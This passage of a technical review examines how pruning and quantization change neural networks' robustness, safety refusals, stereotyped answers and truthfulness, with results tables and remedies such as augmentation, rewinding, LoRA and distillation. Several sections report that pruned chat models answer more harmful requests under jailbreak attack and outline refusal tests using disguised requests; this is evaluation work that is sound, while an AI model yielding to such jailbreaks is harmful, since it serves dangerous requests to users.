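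Von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and safety, and conclude more generally that the first doesn't predict the second. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because their safety score includes resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and the jailbreak scores may be unreliable. The classifier agreed with a person on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers. Several of the published jailbreak scores are identical, to two decimal places, to refusal scores listed for other models, which suggests an error in the table.

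### Calibrating on refusals

The second prediction does better. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned two chat models to 50% sparsity. They calibrated Wanda either on ordinary instructions, with safety-related ones filtered out, or on harmful requests followed by refusals. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered:

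| Model | Pruning | Plain requests answered | Requests answered under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | none | 16% | 9% |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% |
| | magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none | 1% | 1% |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% |

The figures can be compared within each column but not between columns, because the two tests prompted the models differently. When Wanda was calibrated on ordinary instructions, the pruned models answered only a few more plain requests than the unpruned models did, but many more under attack. Calibrating on refusals prevented most of that loss. This may have helped partly because the calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests. With 100 requests, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

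The 60% figure for magnitude pruning may overstate the danger. Chhabra and Khalili counted a request as answered if the output lacked typical refusal phrases, so gibberish would count as an answer.

Chhabra and Khalili also found that one pattern of internal activity drives refusal in both the original and compressed models. Pruning usually moved the layer or token where this pattern was clearest, while quantization left it in place. They link this move to the loss of refusals, but their Llama 3 results don't fit that link well. Calibrating on ordinary instructions left the position unchanged, yet it did more harm than calibrating on refusals, which moved it.

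Chhabra and Khalili's remedy, called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction, adjusts the compressed model after pruning so that it refuses harmful requests more reliably. They report that it improves safety without a statistically significant drop in performance.

### When pruning seems to make a model safer

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning with Wanda can instead make chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, without further training. They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 on 225 harmful tasks. The benefit was related to how safe the model had been before pruning.

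Scores on standard benchmarks held up, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Hasan and colleagues also found that pruned models reacted more strongly to the artificial wording of jailbreaks. If that explains the gain in jailbreak resistance, pruning would help less against harmful requests in plain language.

This result conflicts with the losses that Chhabra and Khalili measured under attack. Both studies pruned a Llama 2 chat model with Wanda and tested it with the same family of automated attacks on AdvBench requests, yet Hasan and colleagues found that pruning helped the model resist them. The amount of pruning may explain part of the difference, since Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights and Hasan and colleagues describe their pruning as moderate. Neither study supports a rule for all models and sparsities.

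A model that answers fewer harmful requests may have become better at recognising them. It may also have started refusing more of everything, or have lost the ability to write a useful answer. In this invented example, each model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful: refused / answered / unusable | Harmless: refused / answered / unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80 / 20 / 0 | 5 / 95 / 0 |
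| Pruned, better at recognising harm | 90 / 10 / 0 | 5 / 95 / 0 |
| Pruned, refuses more of everything | 90 / 10 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 |
| Pruned, less able | 80 / 10 / 10 | 5 / 75 / 20 |

All three pruned models answer ten harmful requests, half as many as the parent, but only the first is an improvement for its users. A test with only harmful requests and two possible outcomes would give all three the same score. Harmless requests are needed to detect the extra refusals, and unusable answers must be counted separately to detect the loss of ability.

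### Stereotypes when the answer is unknown

The clearest case of bias growing behind a good headline score comes from Rath and Maliakkal. They used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, and kept only those whose text doesn't contain the answer. If a passage mentions an older and a younger person and then asks which of them is forgetful, the right answer is that nobody can tell. After pruning with Wanda, the results on 12,148 questions were:

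| Model | Perplexity at 0 / 50 / 70% sparsity | Stereotyped answers at 0 / 50 / 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 / 4.5 / 7.1 | 28.2% / 51.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9 / 13.1 / 67.7 | 6.5% / 6.5% / 33.2% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 4.4 / 5.7 / 19.4 | 14.9% / 14.4% / 38.1% |

Pruning Mistral to 50% sparsity raised its perplexity by only 3.5% but nearly doubled its stereotyped answers. Stereotyped answers increased in all five categories tested, including race, religion and age. The other two models showed no such increase at 50% sparsity, although their perplexity rose much more.

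Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves perplexity adds the most bias. Their results support this only for Mistral. On Phi at 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning led to far more stereotyped answers than Wanda, and on Gemma the two methods were about equal.

A rise in stereotyped answers can also mean that the model answers "unknown" less often. At 70% sparsity, Mistral chose "unknown" 26.5% of the time, down from 60.5%. Among the answers that picked a person, the stereotyped share fell from 71% to 55%. For Gemma and Phi it fell to about 50%, the share expected from choosing between two people at random. These heavily pruned models had mostly lost the tendency to answer "unknown" when the question didn't give enough information.

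Mistral at 50% sparsity is more worrying. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers fell steadily as sparsity rose, so their share at 50% should be no lower than the 26.5% at 70%. That puts the stereotyped share of the remaining answers at about 71% or more. The pruned model picked a person more often than the unpruned model did, and its picks were at least as likely to match the stereotype.

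*UniComp* also found large differences between models. Llama 3.1 agreed with 4.6% of stereotyped statements before pruning and 26.4% after Wanda removed half its weights, while Qwen 2.5's rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. An average over models is therefore a poor guide to the model an engineer plans to use, just as an image classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular group.

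### Truthfulness and forgotten facts

TruthfulQA, the usual test of truthfulness, has 817 questions about common misconceptions. A model can answer a question wrongly because it repeats a popular falsehood or because it has lost the relevant fact, a problem the previous section covers.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues used it in an experiment that bears on whether late training is fragile. They removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B either after training it to follow instructions or before:

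| Method | MMLU, pruned after / before training | TruthfulQA, pruned after / before training |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 48.8% | 57.7% |
| Magnitude | 31.1% / 38.6% | 30.5% / 37.5% |
| Wanda | 36.7% / 39.6% | 41.9% / 35.9% |
| SparseGPT | 39.6% / 41.5% | 57.5% / 36.5% |

Doing the instruction training after pruning improved MMLU scores, but truthfulness stayed at 36 to 38% for all three methods. Pruning must therefore have damaged more than what the instruction training taught, or that training should have restored truthfulness. SparseGPT's high score of 57.5% calls for caution, because the same method scored only 36.7% with a semi-structured pattern that also removes half the weights.

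In newer models, pruning can lower truthfulness scores much more than knowledge scores, or the reverse. At 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, von Rad and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 lost 5 points on MMLU and 16 on TruthfulQA, from 69.9% to 54.0%. Llama 3.1 lost 13 points on MMLU but fewer than 3 on TruthfulQA. Pruning Llama to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda cut its TruthfulQA score to 1.7%. A score that low is more likely to come from answers in the wrong form than from the model repeating nearly every misconception.

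*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) aims to protect truthfulness during pruning, while Chhabra and Khalili's method for improving refusals is applied after pruning.

### Paired checks for a pruned chat model

As in the earlier tests, the parent and pruned models need identical prompts and settings, including the chat format and system instructions for a chat model. The baseline is again a second run of the parent.

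To test refusals, an engineer can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words, and label every answer as a refusal, a usable answer or unusable text. The harmful set should include some of the disguised requests the model may receive in use, because models that handled plain requests well did worse under attack. A person should check a sample of the labels for each type of request, especially if a classifier assigned them.

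To test for bias, an engineer can ask the model the same question about different groups, changing nothing else. Half the questions should leave out the information needed to answer them, and half should include it. When the information is missing, the engineer should count stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers separately for each group. When it is present, the answers show whether the model ignores a stated fact in favour of a stereotype or has just become worse at reading.

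A truthfulness test should pair each question about a misconception with a plain question about the same fact. If the pruned model answers the plain question correctly but repeats the misconception, it has become less truthful. If it gets both wrong, it has probably lost the fact. The test should count "I don't know" answers separately from false ones, since only false answers mislead the user.

McNemar's test applies to all these pairs of answers. If 10% of the refusal decisions flip, then by the earlier formula we need about 690 harmful requests to confirm that the pruned model's refusal rate is within three percentage points of the parent's. With 100 requests, we can only confirm a margin of about eight points, which is too wide for a model the public will use.

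## How to reduce the losses

An engineer whose pruned model fails one of these tests can retrain it on more varied data, train it to imitate its parent, or prune the parent again by a different procedure. The engineer can also prune less and save memory some other way.

### Retraining on corrupted images

Ordinary retraining uses clean images, so it does little to restore accuracy on noisy ones. Liebenwein and colleagues trained and retrained six CIFAR-10 networks on a mix of clean and corrupted images. Each time they drew an image, whether to train the parent network or in any round of retraining, they either applied a randomly chosen corruption or left the image unchanged. They mention nine corruptions in the main text but list only eight in detail: impulse and shot noise, motion and zoom blur, snow, and changes to contrast, shape and resolution. They tested the networks on seven other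 corruptions and on CIFAR10.1.

The results below are for magnitude pruning of individual weights. They give the prune potential, the highest sparsity at which a network stays within half a point of its parent:

| Network | Average, clean training | Average, varied training | Worst case, clean training | Worst case, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 66.7% | 84.7% | 0% | 72.6% |
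| ResNet-56 | 82.3% | 91.3% | 4.6% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-110 | 77.9% | 93.2% | 0% | 88.7% |
| VGG16 | 80.9% | 97.0% | 0% | 96.8% |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0% | 72.7% | 24.9% | 51.8% |
| WRN16-8 | 95.7% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 96.8% |

The averages exaggerate the improvement a little, because the clean-training columns cover all the corruptions, while the other columns leave out those used in training. These included impulse and shot noise, two of the hardest for ResNet-20. The worst-case results are more convincing because Gaussian noise stayed in the test set, and ResNet-20's potential on it had been close to zero.

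But Gaussian noise resembles the two kinds of noise that the network had trained on. Liebenwein and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test sets contain the same four broad types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital faults). They suspect that pruning would do more harm under a very different corruption or an adversarial attack. An engineer can check by leaving one type out of training, for instance by training on blur, weather and digital faults and testing on noise.

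From these experiments they drew four guidelines:

1. Don't prune if the data may shift in unexpected ways during use.
2. Prune moderately if you know some of the likely shifts when you train and prune.
3. Prune to the full extent if you can account for all the shifts during training and pruning.
4. Use data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training images, when you retrain.

The first guideline, taken literally, rules out nearly all pruning, since few people can promise that nothing unexpected will happen. It makes most sense for safety-critical systems, the researchers' main concern. The second guideline doesn't define "moderately", but the lowest prune potential on the held-out corruptions gives a starting figure. For the ResNet-20 with varied training, that figure would be about 73% sparsity instead of 85%.

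### Lottery tickets and rewinding

In *A Winning Hand* (2021), Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues argue that unsuitable pruning methods caused much of the damage reported in earlier studies. They prefer methods from research on lottery tickets. A lottery ticket is a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, starting from the weights it had at or near the beginning of training.

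They compared six methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the network, removes the smallest weights all at once, and trains briefly at a low learning rate (the size of each training step).
- Gradual magnitude pruning is the single-run variant described earlier.
- Weight rewinding trains the network, removes the smallest 20% of the weights, and resets the survivors to their values from early in training. It then trains again, and repeats the cycle until the network is sparse enough.
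- Learning-rate rewinding follows the same cycle but lets the surviving weights keep their trained values. Only the learning rate goes back to its early, higher setting.
- Edgepopup never trains the weights. It starts from random ones and learns which to keep.
- Biprop also searches a random network, and reduces each remaining weight to one of two values.

The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each pair gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted set. The last two methods removed an equal share from every layer.

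| Method | Passes over the training data, for 95% | 80% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 160 | 95.1 / 73.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 200 | 94.6 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 68.0 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 160 | 94.3 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | about 2,080 | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.1 / 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | about 2,080 | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| Edgepopup | 250 | 93.7 / 76.7 | 94.0 / 73.1 |
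| Biprop | 250 | 93.7 / 76.1 | 93.8 / 73.8 |

Pruning 95% of the network's weights with learning-rate rewinding made it more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. At the same sparsity, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on clean images and 5.7 on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy understated the damage. Diffenderfer and colleagues class both fine-tuning and gradual pruning as traditional methods that harm robustness. In this table, though, gradual pruning lowered accuracy less on corrupted images (0.7 points) than on clean ones (1.2), so the damage was already visible in the clean test.

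The column of training passes shows that the comparison lacks a control for training time. Reaching 95% sparsity by rewinding takes 13 rounds, each nearly as long as the original training, so the pruned network trained about 13 times as long as the unpruned one. An unpruned network given the same repeated training might also have improved.

Diffenderfer and colleagues partly separated the effects of extra training and pruning in stages by turning fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time. At 95% sparsity, fine-tuning gave 68.0% accuracy on corrupted images. Training for longer raised this to 70.9%, restarting the learning rate raised it to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. Extra training and pruning in stages therefore each explain part of the gain over fine-tuning. Pruning in four rounds, each removing about 53% of the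 remaining weights, also takes only about 750 passes over the training data instead of 2,080.

### Why two studies of similar methods disagree

Liebenwein and colleagues also restarted the learning rate after each round and kept the surviving weights, which amounts to learning-rate rewinding, yet they found large drops in prune potential. So the choice of method can't fully explain the disagreement.

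Diffenderfer and colleagues point to the size of the starting network, since ResNet-20 is much smaller than ResNet-18. Their own results support this for edgepopup but less clearly for rewinding. At 95% sparsity, with clean training, accuracy on corrupted images changed by these amounts relative to the unpruned network:

| Starting network | Weights | Edgepopup, ranked across the network | Learning-rate rewinding |
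|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | −2.2 points | +0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| WideResNet-18 | 44.7 million | +1.3 | +2.5 |

How the two groups measured success explains more. Diffenderfer and colleagues mostly report averages over all the corruptions, whereas failing on just one is enough for a prune potential of zero. At 95% sparsity, their ResNet-18 with learning-rate rewinding and varied training data beat its unpruned counterpart on average (89.6% against 89.2%). On Gaussian noise, however, it was 2.5 points worse (79.2% against 81.7%), which would have failed the half-point standard.

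*A Winning Hand* proves that a large enough random network very probably contains a sparse subnetwork that closely approximates a given dense one. This supports the claim that a small robust network can exist. The result doesn't explain why a pruned network would be more robust than its parent, and the researchers leave that question open.

### What augmentation and ensembles add

Training data made a far larger difference than the pruning method. Diffenderfer and colleagues tried AugMix, which alters each training image in several random ways and blends the results with the original. They also tried adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. For an unpruned ResNet-18, accuracy was:

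| Training images | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.7% | 46.5% | 88.2% | 78.2% |
| AugMix | 89.2% | 81.7% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Gaussian noise added | 85.6% | 91.3% | 81.9% | 70.6% |

AugMix added 15.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the best pruning method at 95% sparsity. It also made the choice of pruning method matter less. At 95% sparsity, the gap between fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding shrank from 7.6 points with clean training to 4.2 with AugMix. If only one change is possible, changing the training data is therefore probably the better choice. AugMix is designed to exclude alterations that duplicate the test corruptions, so its success is better evidence of protection against new corruptions than the experiment with held-out corruptions.

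Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the network perform worse on images with fog or altered contrast, so an augmentation aimed at one problem can create another. Testing only on noisy images would not reveal this.

Pruned networks are also small enough that combining several is practical. Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned six WideResNet-18s to 95% sparsity, training half with AugMix and half with added noise. For each batch of 100 test images, a gate compared the images with the two kinds of training data and used the three networks trained on the closer match. Accuracy was 96.8% on clean images and 92.75% on corrupted ones, against 95.6% and 89.3% for one unpruned WideResNet-18 trained with AugMix. The gate needs a batch of images with similar corruption, which a camera may not supply. Averaging all six networks without the gate gave 92.7% on corrupted images but took twice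 the computation.

The researchers calculate that the six networks together take up 30% of the memory of the single unpruned one, not counting the masks. Storing each mask at one bit per original weight raises the total to about 49%.

### Which shifts the gains cover

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) examined when pruned networks are more robust than their clean accuracy would predict. They sorted image corruptions by spatial frequency. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter low frequencies, which are gradual variations across broad regions of an image, while random noise changes neighbouring pixels independently and so adds high frequencies.

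Networks found by searching random weights, as edgepopup and biprop do, gained robustness to high-frequency corruptions. On Gaussian noise, those with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse. On low-frequency corruptions such as brightness, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on corrupted images well regardless of the pruning method. It also predicted accuracy well on the new photographs in CIFAR10.1, where it explained 59 to 87% of the variation, depending on the type of pruning. The advantage of networks found in random weights therefore seems to apply more to noise and fine detail than to new photographs in general.

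The gains also depended on the network's design. Without augmentation, Conv8 and VGG16, which lack skip connections, gained more than ResNet-18 on several medium- and high-frequency corruptions. These differences were smaller with augmentation.

Augmentation helped most when its frequencies resembled those of the test images, which fits the table above. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried several other measures of a network's behaviour, including its sensitivity to small input changes, but none was consistently the best predictor of robustness. Their evidence is correlational, so engineers can use it to choose which corruptions to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

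### Removing layers to improve one unfamiliar task

In language models, removing whole layers can raise accuracy on a particular task without retraining. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, studied one such method, TALE, which finds the layer whose removal most improves the score on validation examples from the task, deletes it, and repeats until no further deletion helps.

A 12-layer transformer was trained to infer a function $f(x) = ax + b$ from examples, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. When the range was widened to between −2 and 2, pruning the model with TALE lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344, about 15%. On the original range, the same pruning raised the error from 0.000008 to 0.0118, nearly 1,500 times as high.

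Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on maths problems. On multiple-choice maths questions from MMLU, TALE raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 36.7% to 44.1%, and that of a 120-billion-parameter model from 47.0% to 54.0%. On MATH500, which resembles the fine-tuning data, no deletion improved either model.

Their table therefore shows the 8B model's MATH500 score unchanged at 87.5%, but this is the score of the model with all its layers. The score doesn't show whether the version pruned for MMLU can still solve MATH500 problems, and the result with linear functions suggests that it may have become worse at them.

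The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce internal vectors with unusual lengths and distances, and that some layers amplify the distortion. Removing these layers brings the vectors closer to the pattern seen on familiar data. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have weakened the models on multiple-choice questions, and deleting layers may have undone part of that.

The gains transferred a little to other tasks. The Llama model pruned for high-school maths rose from 66% to 68% on high-school computer science, but that set has only 100 questions, so the improvement is two more correct answers. TALE may suit someone who needs a model for one task and has validation examples for it, but it is a poor way to make a general replacement for the original model.

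### What short retraining restores in a language model

Full retraining of a language model is expensive, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the pruned weights $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

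Gong and colleagues removed attention heads and groups of neurons from models, then fine-tuned the pruned models with rank-16 LoRA. They trained for one pass over a cleaned version of Alpaca, a set of roughly 50,000 instructions with answers. This took 1.2 to 1.9 GPU-hours for an 8B Llama. At 50% pruning, fine-tuning raised the model's average score on 12 tasks from 34.5% to 45.3%. The unpruned model scored 65.2%, so about two-thirds of the loss remained.

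Some abilities recover much better than others. Gong and colleagues removed 20% of Mistral-Small-24B, retrained it in this way, and then quantized it to 4 bits:

| Tasks | Parent | Pruned | Retrained and quantized | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% | 80% |
| Science questions | 63.4% | 56.3% | 59.5% | 45% |
| Commonsense | 73.5% | 67.8% | 69.6% | 32% |
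| Knowledge | 52.3% | 43.5% | 45.5% | 23% |

Quantization may have caused a small loss in each row, so retraining alone might have restored more. This pattern fits the earlier finding that pruned models lose facts before they lose the ability to use a passage. Retraining on a small set of instructions can improve a model's reading and answering, but the set can't contain most of the facts the model has lost. An engineer who needs those facts can prune less or supply documents in the prompt.

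### Learning from the parent

Ordinary training rewards the model only for the token that actually comes next. Distillation uses the parent's probabilities for every possible token as the target. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the parent gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the pruned model's, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)} .$$

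The sum is zero only when the two models' probabilities match exactly. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, the parent gave Canberra 0.50 and Sydney 0.30. A training sentence that ends in "Canberra" trains the pruned model to raise the probability of that one word. Distillation also trains it to match the probabilities the parent gave Sydney, Perth and the rest, so each position supplies more information. This takes more compute, because the parent has to process the training text as well.

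This objective is close to what someone replacing a model wants, because it penalises changed predictions whether or not they are correct. The pruned model may still often disagree with the original. In the distilled 2:4 Llama described earlier, about a fifth of the answers flipped.

Distillation also trains the pruned model to copy its parent only on the chosen text. This may be why the two Minitron models lost most of their refusals while keeping most of their knowledge. If refusals matter, the distillation text should include harmful requests with the parent's refusals. For a reasoning model, it should include complete chains of reasoning. Later instruction training may not make up for leaving these out, since it did not restore truthfulness in the pruned Llama 2 models described earlier.

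### Reducing the loss for a small group

When a pruned model gets worse for one group of people, the theory of Tran and colleagues suggests a change to the training objective. In the earlier example, the smaller group B had a much longer gradient than group A, which raised the bound on its loss. If both groups count equally in training, the condition at the minimum becomes

$$0.5\, g_A + 0.5\, g_B = 0 ,$$

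and the two gradients have the same length. This removes the disadvantage in the bound's first term. The second term, which depends on curvature, can still differ between the groups.

An engineer would apply these weights both when training the parent and when retraining the pruned copy. Equal weighting can lower accuracy for the larger group, and a network trained repeatedly on the same few examples may memorise them. Collecting more examples from the small group avoids this memorisation. The bound is not a guarantee in either case, so the engineer needs to repeat the group tests afterwards.

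### Why equal sparsity is an unfair comparison

Two models at 50% sparsity can differ greatly in size and speed, and a quantized model has no sparsity at all. If memory is the constraint, a fairer unit is the average number of bits per original weight. For unstructured pruning with sparsity $s$ and $b$ bits for each remaining weight, it is

$$(1-s)\,b + 1 ,$$

where the final 1 is the mask. Structured pruning needs no mask. For a model with 8 billion weights, leaving out small overheads, this gives:

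| Version | Bits per original weight | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, 16-bit | 16 | 16 GB |
| 50% unstructured, 16-bit | 9 | 9 GB |
| 50% structured, 16-bit | 8 | 8 GB |
| Unpruned, 8-bit | 8 | 8 GB |
| Unpruned, 4-bit | 4 | 4 GB |
| 25% structured, 4-bit | 3 | 3 GB |
| Unpruned, 3-bit | 3 | 3 GB |

Unstructured pruning alone would have to remove 81% of a 16-bit model's weights to save as much memory as 4-bit quantization, and one-shot pruning already damages many language models at 50%. In the earlier tests of a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, 4-bit versions did far better at competition maths than a version with half its weights pruned, while using less than half the memory.

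### Quantized and smaller models at equal memory

Quantizing a model to lower precision can preserve more accuracy than combining moderate pruning with 4-bit weights. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) compares the two approaches in three mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE, DeepSeek and Moonlight. One version of each model removes a quarter of the experts and stores the remaining weights at 4 bits. The other keeps every expert at 3 bits and the rest of the model at 4 bits, which makes it about the same size. The pruned version scored lower, mainly on MMLU, where the gap was between 2 and 11 points.

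How a model is quantized also affects its accuracy. Storing the attention layers and shared experts at 4 bits instead of 3 raised MMLU by 0.9 points in OLMoE and 8.9 in Moonlight. Every token passes through these parts, so quantizing them too heavily will make pruning look better than it should when the two methods are compared.

When a full model would have to be quantized below 3 bits per weight, pruning can be the better option. In Jha's coding experiments, Qwen3.6 with half its experts removed and 4 to 5 bits per weight at least matched the full 2-bit model of the same size on HumanEval+, and did about equally well on MBPP+. Jha suggests that MBPP+ covers a wider range of tasks and so relies on more of the experts. These results support pruning a specialist model when memory is very tight, but they don't extend to a general assistant.

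The other alternative to pruning is to train a smaller model from the start. For image classifiers, pruning a large network usually works better, and the 90%-sparse ResNet-50 beat a dense network with the same number of weights. But language models pruned in one shot often fail to outperform smaller unpruned ones. The half-pruned multilingual Llama 8B, for example, did no better than the unpruned 3B.

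With retraining and quantization, a pruned language model can score higher than a smaller unpruned one while using less memory. Gong and colleagues' pruned Mistral-Small-24B averaged 63.5% over the 12 tasks and needed 12.1 GB at its peak, while Mistral-7B averaged 61.8% and needed 14.2 GB. But the pruned model used 4-bit weights and Mistral-7B used 16-bit weights, so much of the advantage may come from quantization. Pruning a fifth of the 24 billion weights saves only about 2.4 GB at 4 bits, so the unpruned 24B model would need roughly 14.5 GB at 4 bits, little more than Mistral-7B. Comparing the pruned model with that one would be more informative.

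Combining pruning with quantization usually does little further damage. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that after a quarter of LLaMA2-13B's layers were removed, quantizing the model to 4 bits lowered its average score by another 0.86 points. It also reports that memory fell from 18,866 to 2,545 MB, which is not believable because going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights can reduce memory by at most a factor of four. Ding and colleagues tried both orders on Llama 2 7B. Quantizing first and then removing three layers gave a perplexity of 14.9 on one text set, compared with 15.4 for the reverse order. They suggest that it helps to choose which layers to remove using the model at the precision it will finally run at.

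Speed is often a better reason to prune than memory. Gong and colleagues made an 8B model process prompts 1.58 times as fast by physically removing heads and neurons, which left ordinary dense matrices. But removing experts did not speed up Jha's models on a machine limited by memory bandwidth, because each token still passed through the same number of experts.
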